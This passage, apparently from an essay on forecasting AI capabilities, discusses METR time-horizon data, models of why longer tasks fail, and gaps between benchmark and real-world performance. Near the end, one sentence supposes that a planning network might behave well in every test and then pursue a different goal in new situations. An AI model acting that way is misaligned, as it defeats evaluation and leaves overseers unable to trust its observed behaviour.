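| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
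| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every five months. The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate a limit.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also mean a larger or smaller increase in difficulty for AI, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks,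 though both are tenfold increases.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities kept growing exponentially. Models did worse when the work called for judgement. They designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

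Recent agents reason in writing, use tools and can read their earlier work, so these measurements don't test trained intuition alone. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 failed half of the mathematics problems that take people only a few minutes. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but current systems evidently use extended reasoning to do their longest work.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

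Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Each additional h halves the success rate, as with radioactive decay. Ord's rationale is that a task consists of many steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. On this model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

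In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general formula,

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k),

to METR's data. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is less than 1, the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

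| Task length, compared with the horizon | Constant rate | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

People thus do better than AI agents with the same horizon on very long tasks, and worse on short ones. The value of k changed little as models improved. The improvement came mostly from failing less often at every task length, and there is no clear sign that AI agents' success rates have come to decline with task length in the way people's do.

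A falling failure rate does not show that agents become steadier as they work, because the data come from different tasks of different lengths rather than from following an agent through one task. If an agent is well suited to some kinds of task and badly suited to others, the combined failure rate will fall with length even if the rate for each kind is constant.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes another explanation that fits about as well. It treats a task as an opponent whose strength depends on its length, as in the Elo system. In the simplest form,

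S(t) = h / (h + t),

so the agent succeeds about 9% of the time at ten times its horizon. Long tasks would then fail more often because they are harder, not because small risks add up. This matters for the question of coherence. If risks add up, an agent needs to avoid or repair mistakes over many steps. If long tasks simply contain harder problems, better ideas may help more than greater persistence.

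The available data aren't enough to show which formula is right. METR's curve resembles the Elo formula with an adjustable slope. Ord reports that it fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but its estimate of the 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. So no one knows how long a task current agents can do with the reliability that much useful work requires.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that reduce the need for coherence. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score the tasks automatically, none of them involve other agents, and few require careful use of limited resources or penalize mistakes. A rise from seconds to hours on the same kind of task is still informative about software work, though it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding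 that the measurements reveal almost nothing about wider automation.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's 80% horizons, the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, with figures from inside AI companies. Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's tasks. On real tasks, the 80% horizon for AI was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure comes from data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which Naam adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

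Naam estimates that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap arises because METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth as long. A tenfold correction would leave a gap of about three to four times, so real work is still harder for AI, but by much less than the raw comparison suggests.

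Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that none of the six models tested on Epoch AI's real tasks met its standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's general capability index.

### What each view predicts

If powerful AI is mainly a planner, giving it more computation when it makes a decision should bring large gains, even on work unlike its training data. The gap between its coding and its judgement should close as planning improves, possibly suddenly. Its repeated failures should be consistent with one another, because they come from a wrong goal. The present gap is some evidence against this view of current systems, but weaker evidence about a future system that plans much better.

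Millidge's view predicts rapid progress where developers can easily collect examples or rewards, and slow progress elsewhere. This prediction fits the current pattern best. A forecaster who accepts it should focus mainly on what developers can train on. If they found a reliable way to reward good research judgement, for instance, the lag in that area could shrink quickly. Diminishing returns would limit progress from scale alone. If errors fell in proportion to computation to the power −0.1, halving them would take about 1,000 times as much computation.

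If a network may have learned to plan, its past behaviour is a less reliable basis for forecasts. It might handle an unfamiliar problem better than its training suggests because it has learned a general way to search. It might also behave well in every test and then pursue a different goal in a new situation. Forecasters would need success rates and evidence from inside the network, such as results from the experiments that changed the Sokoban agent's plans.

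If Sohl-Dickstein is right, even very capable models will fail at long tasks in many different ways. Checking outputs and making repeated attempts should then help a great deal, as they have in mathematics. Progress should be slower where mistakes are harmful and hard to undo.
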